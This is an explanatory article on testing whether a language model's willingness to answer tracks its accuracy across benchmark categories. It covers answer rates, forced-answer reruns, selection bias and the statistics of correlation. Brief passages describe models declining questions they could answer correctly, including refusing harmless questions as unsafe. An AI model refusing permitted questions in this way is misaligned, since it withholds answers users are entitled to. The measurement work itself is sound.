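# Does a language model's willingness to answer track its accuracy across question categories, and how can this be tested?

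## What does it mean for a model's willingness to answer to track its accuracy?

When asked a factual question, a large language model often gives a fluent answer whether or not it is true, but it may also decline with a reply such as "I don't know". Models differ widely in how often they decline, and a single model may decline more in some subjects than in others. For example, it might attempt nine in ten questions about geography but only half of those about law. A model's willingness to answer tracks its accuracy if it attempts more questions in the subjects where it is more often right.

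The question matters in practice because users can see how readily a model answers but not how accurate it is. A lawyer who tries a model for a week will notice whether it tends to answer or hold back, but can learn whether its answers are right only by checking them, which is usually the work the lawyer wanted to avoid. Users therefore naturally take a model's readiness to answer in a field as a sign of competence there. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, advised readers in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) to choose a model by field rather than by overall rank, because no model led in every field it tested. In a field without published results, users who want to follow that advice have little evidence except how the model behaves.

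### What a factual benchmark records

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers. Many older benchmarks record only whether a reply is right, so an admission of ignorance scores the same as a false statement. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark that sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted.

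OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which announced the benchmark, illustrates the classes by asking which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a reply is correct if it contains his name and nothing that contradicts it. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that gives both names. A reply is not attempted if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know the answer to that question" or a suggestion that the user look it up online.

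A second language model sorts the replies, given the question and the reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand, 100 from each class, and disagreed with the grader on two. Hedged replies are harder to sort, and whether they count as attempts depends on the grading instructions. Under the SimpleQA rules, a right answer followed by an admission of doubt is still correct, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted when the reference figure is 120k. The original rules marked a reply incorrect if it listed several candidates without settling on one. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned version of the benchmark, reclassified such replies as not attempted. The same replies can therefore yield a lower answer rate under the newer rules.

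### The answer rate and three kinds of accuracy

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about law. The model answers 45 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and declines the other 40. The tester then asks the same questions again and requires an answer to each. This time the model gets 50 right, the same 45 plus 5 of the 40 it had declined.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | Questions attempted, as a share of all questions | 60 / 100 = 60% |
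| Accuracy on answered questions | Correct answers, as a share of questions attempted | 45 / 60 = 75% |
| Overall accuracy | Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 45 / 100 = 45% |
| Forced-answer accuracy | Correct answers, as a share of all questions, when the model must answer every one | 50 / 100 = 50% |

The first three come from a single run, and overall accuracy equals the answer rate times accuracy on answered questions (0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45). Wei and colleagues call overall accuracy "overall correct" and accuracy on answered questions "correct given attempted". In benchmark results, "accuracy" alone usually means overall accuracy.

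Measuring forced-answer accuracy requires the second run, but models do not always comply with an order to answer. The research organisation Epoch AI has found a wording that nearly always works. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, since August 2026 its testers have added a short instruction to each question, which begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and tells the model that a wrong guess carries no penalty. They chose it after trying nine candidate instructions, as well as the question alone, on 12 models. Across the models they retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Scores from such runs are close to forced-answer accuracy. However, they contain almost no information about which questions a model would have declined without the instruction, so the answer rate has to come from a run that omits it.

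Some benchmarks add a fourth grade, "partially correct". Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper describing the Artificial Analysis benchmark, uses it for replies that are accurate but less detailed than the question requires, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. A partial answer is an attempt, so it raises the answer rate, but it does not count as correct in any of the accuracy measures.

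The same paper defines two further scores that appear in published tables. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and non-attempts. In the law example it is 15 / 55, or 27%. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong, which is 15 / 60, or 25%. The two figures are close here but can differ widely. The Omniscience Index is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect answers, per 100 questions, which gives 45 − 15 = 30. Neither score can replace the answer rate, because both depend on what the model knows as well as how readily it answers.

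### Abstention and policy refusal

Abstention is when a model declines a question because it lacks the knowledge or has low confidence in its answer. Policy refusal is when it declines because the request appears unsafe or disallowed. Only abstention bears directly on whether a model answers where it is accurate. A model that declines a question about drug doses because the subject appears dangerous may still be able to answer it correctly.

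Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer and gives three grounds for it: the question is defective or unanswerable, the model is not confident enough, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. The narrower sense used here corresponds to the second ground. The first matters less for the benchmarks in this section because their designers tried to include only questions with one definite answer.

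*AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that models should often not answer, uses yet another definition of abstention. Its grading instructions include "I don't know", "I am not sure", expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out a flaw in the question. A correct answer given with strong doubt could therefore count as an abstention on AbstentionBench and as a correct attempt on SimpleQA.

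*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which abstention and safety refusal produced different replies to the same question. The researchers identified one direction in a model's internal activity associated with abstention and another associated with safety refusal. They pushed the model along each in turn while it answered a harmless trivia question about who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person when pushed towards abstention, but "I can't provide information on that" when pushed towards refusal. Another model, Gemma 3, refused on the ground that the question called for sexually suggestive content.

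However, the separation inside the models is incomplete. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three reasons for not answering (an ambiguous question, a limit of the model's knowledge and a safety concern) and reports that the corresponding directions are partly shared. Training a model to be more cautious about dangerous requests could therefore also change how often it says it does not know.

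Benchmark data usually combine refusals with abstentions due to ignorance. SimpleQA's definition of "not attempted" doesn't mention reasons, and the AA-Omniscience grading instructions explicitly put refusals in that class, along with statements of ignorance. Both therefore lower the measured answer rate, and anyone who wants to measure abstention alone has to read the replies.

### One data point per category

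A category is a group of questions that share a topic label, such as law or geography. To test whether willingness tracks accuracy across categories, an analyst computes the answer rate and one of the accuracy measures for each category, then plots each category as a point, with answer rate on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The category correlation, written *r*, is the correlation coefficient for these points. It measures how closely they follow a straight line and ranges from −1 to +1. At +1, all the points lie on a rising line, so the model is more accurate in categories where it answers more often. At −1, they lie on a falling line, so the model is less accurate in those categories. Near zero, a straight line through the points barely helps predict a category's accuracy from its answer rate. A category correlation is meaningful only when the accuracy measure is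 named.

Each category supplies one point, so 6,000 questions in 42 categories give only 42 observations for testing whether willingness to answer tracks accuracy across categories. Each point is an average, so it does not show which questions in the category the model attempted.

The coefficient also does not reflect how large the differences between categories are. A model might attempt 90%, 92% and 94% of the questions in three categories, with forced-answer accuracy of 20%, 40% and 60%. These points lie exactly on a rising line, so *r* is +1. The answer rates rank the categories correctly, but the 90% rate gives users no useful warning that the model can answer only 20% of the questions in the weakest category correctly.

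### Benchmarks with topic labels

SimpleQA dates from October 2024 and contains 4,326 short questions by paid writers. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time, supported by a web page. A second person answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only those where the two agreed. From a further check of 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the set is faulty. To make the questions hard for the models of the day, the writers were shown four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could proceed with a question only if at least one reply was wrong.

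A ChatGPT classifier assigned the topic labels after the questions were written. Science and technology is the largest group with 858 questions, followed by politics with 709 and art with 550. Nobody designed these groups to represent their fields, so a model's accuracy "in art" is its accuracy on the difficult art questions that the writers happened to think of. That accuracy can still be compared with the model's answer rate, since both are measured on the same questions, but it doesn't support conclusions about art in general.

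Haas and colleagues at Google found that the original SimpleQA contained, for example, 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Accuracy on a topic that includes such a cluster partly measures knowledge of one narrow kind of fact. For SimpleQA Verified, they removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another, excluded those whose sources restrict the use of their pages by AI developers, rebalanced topics and answer types, and corrected reference answers. Where they had a choice, they kept questions that leading models had got wrong. This left 1,000 questions. Epoch AI's breakdown lists 18% of them under politics and only 5%, or about 50 questions, under history. There are eight topic labels, including "other", so a correlation across categories on this benchmark rests on at most eight points.

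AA-Omniscience suits the purpose better. The original November 2025 version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt gives them a reason to decline by stating that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. It also names the topic and a narrower category before the question, so a model could decline more or less often in response to the label alone.

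The original benchmark's 6,000 questions average about 143 per topic. Jackson and colleagues released a tenth of them to the public, about 14 per topic, and warn that this sample is too small for reliable results by domain or category. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 keeps the 42 topics but has 3,000 questions, or about 71 per topic. The company removed the questions that had become too easy and those it had published, and added some new ones. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so an analyst who wants one point per topic should take all of them from the same version.

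### Between categories and within them

The statement that a model "answers when it knows" could describe two different abilities. The model may answer more often in fields where it is more accurate, or it may choose the questions within a field that it is more likely to get right. Suppose a model attempts 80% of geography questions and 40% of law questions, is much more accurate in geography, and declines at random within each field. This model has only the first ability, so users can tell from its answer rates that it is more reliable in geography, but its answers to the law questions it attempts are no more likely to be right than the answers it would have given to the ones it declined.

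A second model, also stronger in geography than in law, might attempt half of the questions in each field, choosing the ones it is most likely to get right. Its answer rates would be equal, so they don't reflect its greater accuracy in geography. Within each field, though, it is still more likely to be right on the questions it answers than on those it skips.

The category correlation measures the first model's ability to answer a larger share of questions in its stronger categories. The second model answers selectively within a category, attempting the questions it is more likely to get right and skipping the others. Question-level discrimination measures this second ability by how well the decision to answer separates questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. A real model may have both abilities, only one, or neither.

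## Which accuracy should the answer rate be compared with?

The three accuracy measures can correlate very differently with the answer rate across categories, even for the same model on the same questions. In the invented example below, a model is asked 1,000 questions in each of eight categories. It attempts 90% of them in the first category and five percentage points fewer in each successive category. When a tester later makes it answer the questions it skipped, it gets 10% of them right in every category.

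| Category | Answer rate | Accuracy on answered questions | Overall accuracy | Forced-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 62% | 55.8% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 85% | 50% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 80% | 58% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 75% | 66% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 70% | 48% | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| 6 | 65% | 60% | 39.0% | 42.5% |
| 7 | 60% | 54% | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| 8 | 55% | 58% | 31.9% | 36.4% |
| **Correlation with answer rate** | | **0.10** | **0.85** | **0.81** |

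In category 8, for instance, the model attempts 550 questions and gets 319 right, which is 58% of those it attempted and 31.9% of all 1,000. The forced pass adds 45 correct answers from the 450 skipped questions, for a total of 364.

An analyst would find the model's willingness to answer almost unrelated to its accuracy on answered questions but closely related to its overall accuracy, with no arithmetical mistake in either calculation.

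Which model appears more accurate can also depend on whether accuracy is measured over all questions or only those attempted. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 16 models on SimpleQA. GPT-4.1 declined 6% of the questions and got 34% of all questions right, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% and got 9% right. But on the questions each model attempted, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 58% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 36%.

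### Why overall accuracy rises with the answer rate

As in the law example, overall accuracy is the answer rate times accuracy on answered questions. With *N* questions in a category, *n* attempts and *k* correct answers, the number of attempts cancels:

*k*/*N* = (*n*/*N*) × (*k*/*n*).

An analyst who correlates the answer rate with overall accuracy is therefore correlating a quantity with a multiple of itself.

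For example, suppose a model would get exactly half of the questions right in every category, but whether it answers a question is random, with a probability that differs by category. If it answers 90% of the questions in one category and 55% in another, its overall accuracy is 45% in the first and 27.5% in the second. Across categories, the correlation between answer rate and overall accuracy is exactly +1, even though the model is equally capable in all of them and is no more likely to answer the questions it would get right.

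Real categories differ in accuracy as well, which weakens the effect without removing it. Write *A* for the answer rate and *C* for accuracy on answered questions, and suppose the two vary independently across categories. The covariance of *A* with overall accuracy is then

E[*A* × *AC*] − E[*A*] E[*AC*] = E[*C*] × (E[*A*²] − E[*A*]²),

which is the mean of *C* times the variance of *A*. This is positive whenever the model gets some questions right and its answer rate varies.

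The size of the resulting correlation depends on how widely each factor varies relative to its own mean. If *v* stands for the standard deviation divided by the mean, the correlation is approximately

*v*<sub>A</sub> / √(*v*<sub>A</sub>² + *v*<sub>C</sub>²).

When the two factors have equal relative variation, the formula gives 0.71. In the eight-category example, *v*<sub>A</sub> is 0.158 and *v*<sub>C</sub> is 0.099, so it gives 0.85. This matches the correlation in the table, even though the formula assumes that willingness and accuracy on answered questions are unrelated. A high correlation between answer rate and overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model answers where it is accurate. A negative correlation would be more informative, because accuracy on answered questions would have to fall steeply enough, as the answer rate rises, to outweigh the built-in effect.

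Statisticians have known about this kind of problem since 1897, when Karl Pearson described "spurious correlation" in a paper for the Royal Society. He was concerned with biologists who compared bones by their ratios. G. Udny Yule, who developed the main interpretations of correlation with Pearson (Aldrich, *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, 1995), explained the result in a textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. If someone groups measurements of three bones in threes at random, then divides two of the measurements in each group by the third, the two ratios will be positively correlated, probably at close to 0.5. This happens even though the bones in a group are unrelated, because both ratios are small when the shared bone is large.

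Answer rate and overall accuracy are linked by a shared multiplier, the number of questions attempted, whereas Pearson's ratios were linked by a shared divisor. They also have a common denominator, the total number of questions, but it is 1,000 throughout the example and so can't produce a correlation. Yule's textbook covers shared multipliers too. If two ratios are uncorrelated, multiplying both by a common factor produces a similar spurious correlation between the products. The effect can be stronger here than for the bones because the answer rate is the common factor itself, while each of Pearson's ratios also has a numerator that varies on its own.

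Yule added that such correlations need not mislead. Whether they do depends on which quantities the causes under study directly determine. A high correlation with overall accuracy reflects a real relationship if the model answers more questions in a category because it knows more of the answers, but it is an artefact if the model answers more for some unrelated reason. A single run of the benchmark can produce the same correlation in both cases.

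### Accuracy on answered questions comes from a selected set

Accuracy on answered questions removes the built-in correlation because it divides by the number of attempts, but it depends on which questions the model answers. Pan and colleagues gave models the same SimpleQA questions under four prompts that encouraged declining to different degrees. For the four models whose changes they list, the most cautious prompt produced lower overall accuracy than the least cautious one, but higher accuracy on answered questions. The prompts didn't change what the models had learned in training, and both measures changed because the models answered fewer questions.

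*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) addresses a similar difficulty in research on bail decisions. A court may want to know how well a computer program predicts which defendants will fail to return for trial. The records show whether released defendants returned, but nobody knows whether those kept in jail would have. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) writes this as an outcome *Y* that is 0 or 1 if the decision *D* is 1, and missing otherwise. The same notation describes a benchmark with an option to decline if *D* is whether the model answers and *Y* is whether its answer is correct.

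The missing outcomes matter because judges try to release the defendants who are likely to return, rather than a random selection. The rate of return among released defendants is therefore a poor guide to the rate among all defendants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the same problem well beyond criminal justice, wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as a current obstacle to testing AI tools in such settings, because the data come from the decision process that the tools are meant to improve.

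The first run, with 8,000 questions, doesn't show whether forced-answer accuracy rises or falls with the answer rate across the eight categories, because the outcomes for skipped questions are missing. In category 1 the model skipped 100 questions, so its forced-answer accuracy must lie between 55.8% and 65.8%. In category 8 it skipped 450, so the range is 31.9% to 76.9%. If the model got every skipped question wrong, forced-answer accuracy would equal overall accuracy, and its correlation with the answer rate would be 0.85. If it got them all right, the correlation would be −0.72.

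### Making the model answer what it skipped

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, relies on the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. They needed it because they could not ask courts to release everyone and then count who returned to court. Testing a language model is simpler, because the tester can rerun the skipped questions and require an answer.

Pan and colleagues do this in two passes. In the first, the model may answer or decline. In the second, it gets only the questions it declined, with a prompt that tells it always to answer and includes ten worked examples, each with a definite reply. If the model still declines, they mark its reply incorrect. They keep the first-pass grade for questions the model answered and use the second-pass grade for the rest. They designed the procedure to calculate the Refusal Index, a measure of question-level discrimination,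 but the same grades can also be used to calculate forced-answer accuracy for each category.

If *S* is the share of skipped questions that the model gets right in the second pass, then

forced-answer accuracy = *A* × *C* + (1 − *A*) × *S*.

The answer rate, *A*, also appears in this formula, but it does not by itself create a correlation. If a model abstains at random, it is, apart from chance, as accurate on the questions it skips as on those it answers. *S* then equals *C*, and *A* cancels out, leaving only *C*.

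This lets the second pass distinguish two models that look identical after the first. Suppose a second model has the same answer rates as the one in the eight-category example, and the same accuracy on answered questions, but skips questions at random. When forced to answer the questions it skipped, it gets the same share right as it did on those it chose to answer.

| Correlation of answer rate with | Model that gets 10% of skipped questions right | Model that skips at random |
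|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answered questions | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Forced-answer accuracy | 0.81 | 0.10 |

The first model can answer more questions correctly in the categories where it is more willing to answer, while the second has almost no such tendency. The results of the first pass don't distinguish the two models.

Psychologists used the design long before language models existed. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, studied how people decide which memories to report. They used "free report" for conditions where people may decline to answer, as when a witness in court says "I don't remember", and "forced report" for conditions where people must answer every item, as in some multiple-choice tests. They also distinguished "output-bound" measures, which count only the answers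 a person gives, from "input-bound" measures, which count every item. These correspond to accuracy on answered questions and overall accuracy, which are equal under forced report.

In their first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a general-knowledge test of 60 questions. About half had to recall the answers, and the others chose from five options. Everyone first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate how likely each answer was to be right. They then retook the test, but this time they could skip questions. Some students won a shekel for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer. The others lost ten shekels for each wrong answer.

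Students who had to recall the answers got 46.7% of the questions right under forced report. With permission to skip and the milder penalty, 76.4% of the answers they gave were right, but correct answers fell to 38.0% of all questions. In the multiple-choice group, accuracy rose from 63.5% under forced report to 84.4% of answers given, while correct answers fell to 47.3% of all questions. Permission to skip therefore raised accuracy on the answers given and lowered the share of all questions answered correctly, with no change in what the students knew. A later memory study, *The effects of distraction on metacognition and metacognition on distraction*, measures the gain in accuracy by subtracting forced-report accuracy from accuracy on the answers given. By that measure, the recall group gained about 30 percentage points.

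The forced phase also showed why the students' accuracy rose. On average, they had rated the answers they later gave as 89% likely to be right, and the answers they later withheld as 29% likely. These ratings helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, particularly in the recall group. Koriat and Goldsmith had simulated a respondent who gets half of the answers right and whose confidence is unrelated to correctness. As with the coin-tossing model, when this respondent withholds more answers, accuracy on the remaining ones stays the same, at 50%, while the share of all questions answered correctly falls steadily.

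A second experiment, with 30 students, came close to that situation by including "deceptive" questions, such as one asking for the capital of Australia, to which many people confidently reply "Sydney". The students' average confidence was almost the same on deceptive questions (32%) as on ordinary ones (31%), but under forced report they got only 12% of the deceptive questions right, against 28% of the ordinary ones. They still relied on their confidence when they could choose which questions to answer. If the two sets are treated as categories, the result shows that people can be about equally confident in two categories and less than half as accurate in one of them. The students' choices didn't affect this measured difference in accuracy, because forced report required them to answer every question.

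### Does the order to answer change the answers?

The second pass is useful only if it measures what the model would have answered had it not declined, but the instruction to answer might change that answer. A prompt that describes the exercise as a guessing game could make the model careless with questions it could have worked out, and a stern prompt might draw out more effort than usual. In a judge's decision about whether to release a defendant, the missing outcome is what the defendant would do if released, which is fairly well defined. A model's forced answer may vary with the wording of the instruction.

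The available evidence suggests that the change is usually small. In Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment, only 1.1% of answers differed between the forced and free phases. In their second, fewer than 0.8% differed. That experiment reversed the order of the phases for half of the students, which had little or no effect on the results. This consistency is less surprising given that people can remember what they wrote a few minutes earlier.

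A language model that sees each question in a fresh conversation has no such memory. Pan and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, including the one that demands an answer, on the questions the model answered under both. The two answers were either both correct or both incorrect more than 90% of the time.

That is only somewhat reassuring, because SimpleQA is hard and several of the tested models got most of their attempted answers wrong. Two unrelated sets of answers, each 10% correct, would get the same verdict on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), since both are usually wrong. The comparison also leaves out the skipped questions, which matter most, because they have no first-pass answer to compare with the forced one.

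A better reply to the objection is that many such changes don't affect the category correlation. Raising or lowering accuracy by the same number of percentage points in every category leaves *r* unchanged, so a forcing prompt distorts the correlation only if it changes accuracy more in some categories than in others.

This is a reason to put every question through the forced pass, including those the model answered the first time. If the second pass covers only skipped questions, a prompt that reduces accuracy lowers the score most in the categories with the most skips, which inflates the correlation. Suppose the model in the eight-category example could get 20% of its skipped questions right, but the prompt cut this to the 10% in the table. The measured correlation would be 0.81 when the true figure was 0.74. That error is tolerable, but a full second run avoids it if the prompt reduces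 accuracy equally in every category. A full run also lets the tester check, in each category, whether the model does as well when forced to answer questions it had already answered freely. Trying several wordings of the prompt would give some idea of how much accuracy on the skipped questions depends on the wording.

Lucky guesses also make forced scores harder to interpret. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models true-or-false logic problems with "Unknown" as an extra option, which itself prompted many of the abstentions. When the researchers removed that option and reran the problems on which the models had chosen it, the models got about 66% right. This shows that the models had declined problems they could solve, but random guessing alone would have scored about 50%. If a model either knows an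 answer or guesses blindly, a score of 66% means it knew about a third of the answers.

Guessing of this kind raises scores more in weak categories than in strong ones. If every category uses the same question format, the increase is proportional to the share of questions the model doesn't know, so the correlation with answer rate stays the same apart from some added noise. If some categories consist of true-or-false questions and others require a name or a date, the forced scores are not comparable. Benchmarks of short open questions, such as SimpleQA, largely avoid this problem because a blind guess is rarely right.

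### The question each measure answers

| Accuracy measure | What its correlation with the answer rate addresses | In the eight-category example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answered questions | Are the model's answers more often right in the categories where it answers more? | 0.10 |
| Overall accuracy | Do users get a correct answer to more of their questions in those categories? | 0.85 |
| Forced-answer accuracy | Could the model answer more of the questions correctly in those categories? | 0.81 |

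A lawyer deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know the model's accuracy on the questions it answers. For the model in the example, the lawyer would learn very little from knowing that it answers readily in one field and hesitates in another. Someone choosing which tasks to hand over to the model may care more about its accuracy on all questions, with declined questions counted as wrong, because a person still has to answer those. In that case, the correlation between answer rate and accuracy on all questions accurately describes the service users receive, even if it reveals little about the model's judgement.

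To test whether a model is more willing to answer where it is more capable, the answer rate should be compared with forced-answer accuracy, because only that measure scores the model on the same complete set of questions however often it chose to answer. Many published results come from a single run in which the model could skip questions, so they don't include forced-answer accuracy. An analyst who has only such a run can still report the correlation between answer rate and accuracy on answered questions, along with the range in which each category's forced-answer accuracy could lie. That range runs from overall accuracy to overall accuracy plus the share of questions skipped. The ranges are narrow when the model skips few questions, and a second run would then add little, but they are too wide to rank the categories when a model declines 85% of the questions, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on SimpleQA.

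## How is the correlation across categories calculated and tested?

The correlation is easy to compute once an analyst has chosen an accuracy measure. It is harder to make the decisions that come first and to judge how much a coefficient from eight points, or even 42, can show. The analyst fixes the categories and exclusions, grades the replies, tabulates the rates, plots them, computes the coefficient, gives an interval and runs a test, in that order. The eight-category example from the previous section illustrates each step. Unless stated otherwise, accuracy is measured on answered questions, which gave *r* = 0.10 in that example.

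### Decisions to make before grading

The analyst should list the categories before seeing any results. AA-Omniscience can be divided into 42 topics or six domains, and SimpleQA Verified has an "other" label that may or may not count as a category. The analyst should also record in advance the accuracy measure, the coefficient, any weights, and how to treat partial answers and policy refusals. These choices can change the result considerably, and an analyst who chose which categories to exclude after seeing the results could report a correlation of either sign. In the example, dropping category 1 changes *r* from 0.10 to −0.13, while dropping category 2 raises it to 0.36.

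A category with only a dozen questions gives unreliable rates, so it is reasonable to set a minimum size. The minimum should apply to the number of questions in the category, not the number the model attempted. A rule such as "at least 50 attempts" removes the categories where the model declines most, and these provide much of the evidence on whether it declines in the right categories. If the model attempts nothing in a category, its accuracy on answered questions is undefined there, so the analyst has to leave the category out and say so, although its forced-answer accuracy can still be measured.

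### From graded replies to a plot

Grading should produce one row per question, with its category, whether the model attempted it and whether the answer was correct. After a second run, each row should also show whether the forced answer was correct. These rows are worth keeping because some of the methods below need more than the category totals.

The analyst then counts questions, attempts and correct answers in each category and converts the counts to rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing each rate with its standard error and the number of questions. The standard error measures how much the rate would typically change if the benchmark had drawn different questions of the same kind. For a share *p* of *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In category 8, the model got 58% of 550 attempts right, so the standard error is 2.1 percentage points.

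This formula treats the questions as independent draws from a much larger set. Groups of closely related questions, such as those about Colombian municipalities in SimpleQA, carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that accounting for such grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

The plot comes before the coefficient because a single number can hide the shape of a relationship. Wagenmakers, Verhagen and Ly (2015) warn in *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation* that a zero correlation is misleading when the points form a U. That could easily happen here if a model answers accurately both in fields it knows thoroughly, where it attempts nearly every question, and in fields where it attempts only the few questions it is sure of. If its accuracy were lowest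 in fields where it attempts a moderate share of the questions, *r* could be close to zero despite an obvious pattern in the plot.

### The Pearson and Spearman coefficients

The usual correlation coefficient is Pearson's. With *A*ᵢ for the answer rate in category *i*, *C*ᵢ for its accuracy, and bars for the means across categories, it is

*r* = Σ(*A*ᵢ − *Ā*)(*C*ᵢ − *C̄*) / √[Σ(*A*ᵢ − *Ā*)² × Σ(*C*ᵢ − *C̄*)²].

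In the example, the mean answer rate is 72.5% and the mean accuracy is 57%. The table shows each category's distance from these means in percentage points and the ranks used to calculate Spearman's coefficient.

| Category | Answer rate minus mean | Accuracy minus mean | Product | Rank by answer rate | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +17.5 | +5 | +87.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | +12.5 | −7 | −87.5 | 2 | 7 |
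| 3 | +7.5 | +1 | +7.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | +2.5 | +9 | +22.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | −2.5 | −9 | +22.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | −7.5 | +3 | −22.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | −12.5 | −3 | +37.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | −17.5 | +1 | −17.5 | 8 | 4.5 |

The products add up to 50. The squared distances add up to 1,050 for the answer rate and 256 for accuracy, so *r* = 50 / √(1,050 × 256) = 0.096, or 0.10 after rounding. Categories 1 and 2 have the largest products, which cancel exactly, so dropping either category changes the result a lot.

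Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks. Tied categories share the average of their ranks, as categories 3 and 8 do. Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, give the shortcut

*r*ₛ = 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between a category's two ranks and *n* is the number of categories. The shortcut is exact only without ties, but a single tie makes little difference. Here the squared differences add up to 68.5 and *r*ₛ is 0.18.

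Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman's measures how consistently accuracy rises with the answer rate, whatever the shape of the curve. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity* gives an example of a curve where one quantity always rises with the other, but Pearson's coefficient is only 0.78. Answer rates are likely to produce such curves because they cannot exceed 100%. For example, a model might attempt 97%, 98% and 99% of questions in its three best categories while its accuracy in them ranges from 60% to 90%.

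Spearman's coefficient suits answer rates that bunch near 0% or 100%, and questions about whether categories with higher answer rates also have higher accuracy. It ignores the size of the gaps, so a half-point difference in accuracy between neighbouring ranks, which may be chance, counts as much as a ten-point difference. Pearson's coefficient suits roughly linear relationships in which the size of the differences matters. If the two coefficients differ substantially, plotting answer rate against accuracy usually shows why.

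### The influence of a single category

Suppose the benchmark had a ninth category, in which the model attempted 10% of the questions and got 20% of those right. Adding this one category would raise Pearson's coefficient from 0.10 to 0.82 (with a *p*-value below 0.01) and Spearman's from 0.18 to 0.43.

Using ranks limits the ninth category's effect on the correlation, because it can only rank last, however far below the others it lies. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* reports a simulation in which one outlier was added to 100 unrelated observations. Pearson's coefficient rose more the further away the outlier lay, while Spearman's did not depend on the distance. With only eight other points, however, ranking last on both measures still has a large effect.

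Several outliers can distort both coefficients. *Robust Correlation Analyses* reports simulations in which 10% of the observations were outliers in both variables. Pearson's coefficient estimated the true correlation correctly in 5% of the cases and Spearman's in 49%. "Skipped" correlations, which remove outlying points before computing the coefficient, did so in every case. However, removing a point is hard to justify when each point is a whole field. The ninth category could be the clearest evidence that the model answers less often where it is less accurate. It is better to keep it and report how *r* changes when each category is left out in turn, which would show that the 0.82 depends entirely on one field.

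Weighting by category size can have a similar effect. To compute a weighted correlation, the analyst uses weighted means and multiplies each term in the three sums by the category's weight. If category 1 had five times as many questions as each of the others, with the same rates, the weighted correlation would be 0.37. If category 2 were the large one instead, it would be −0.24. In both cases, the eight categories are equivalent to about 4.5 equally weighted ones, by the common approximation (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*².

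Equal weights suit a question about fields, such as whether the model answers more often in fields where it is more accurate. For a question about a typical query, each field should be weighted by how often users ask about it. The number of benchmark questions in a field is a poor substitute, because it depends on what the benchmark's writers chose to ask. Fields with more questions have less noisy rates, which is a separate reason to give them more weight. Weighting by the number of attempts is a mistake for either kind of question, because it gives extra influence to fields with high answer rates.

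### Fisher's interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. The standard interval for a correlation uses a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which is useful because the sampling distribution of *r* is lopsided when the correlation is strong. The analyst first converts *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

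which varies approximately normally, with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3). In the example, *z* is 0.097 and the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.447. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.780 to 0.973. Converting both ends back to correlations gives about −0.65 to 0.75.

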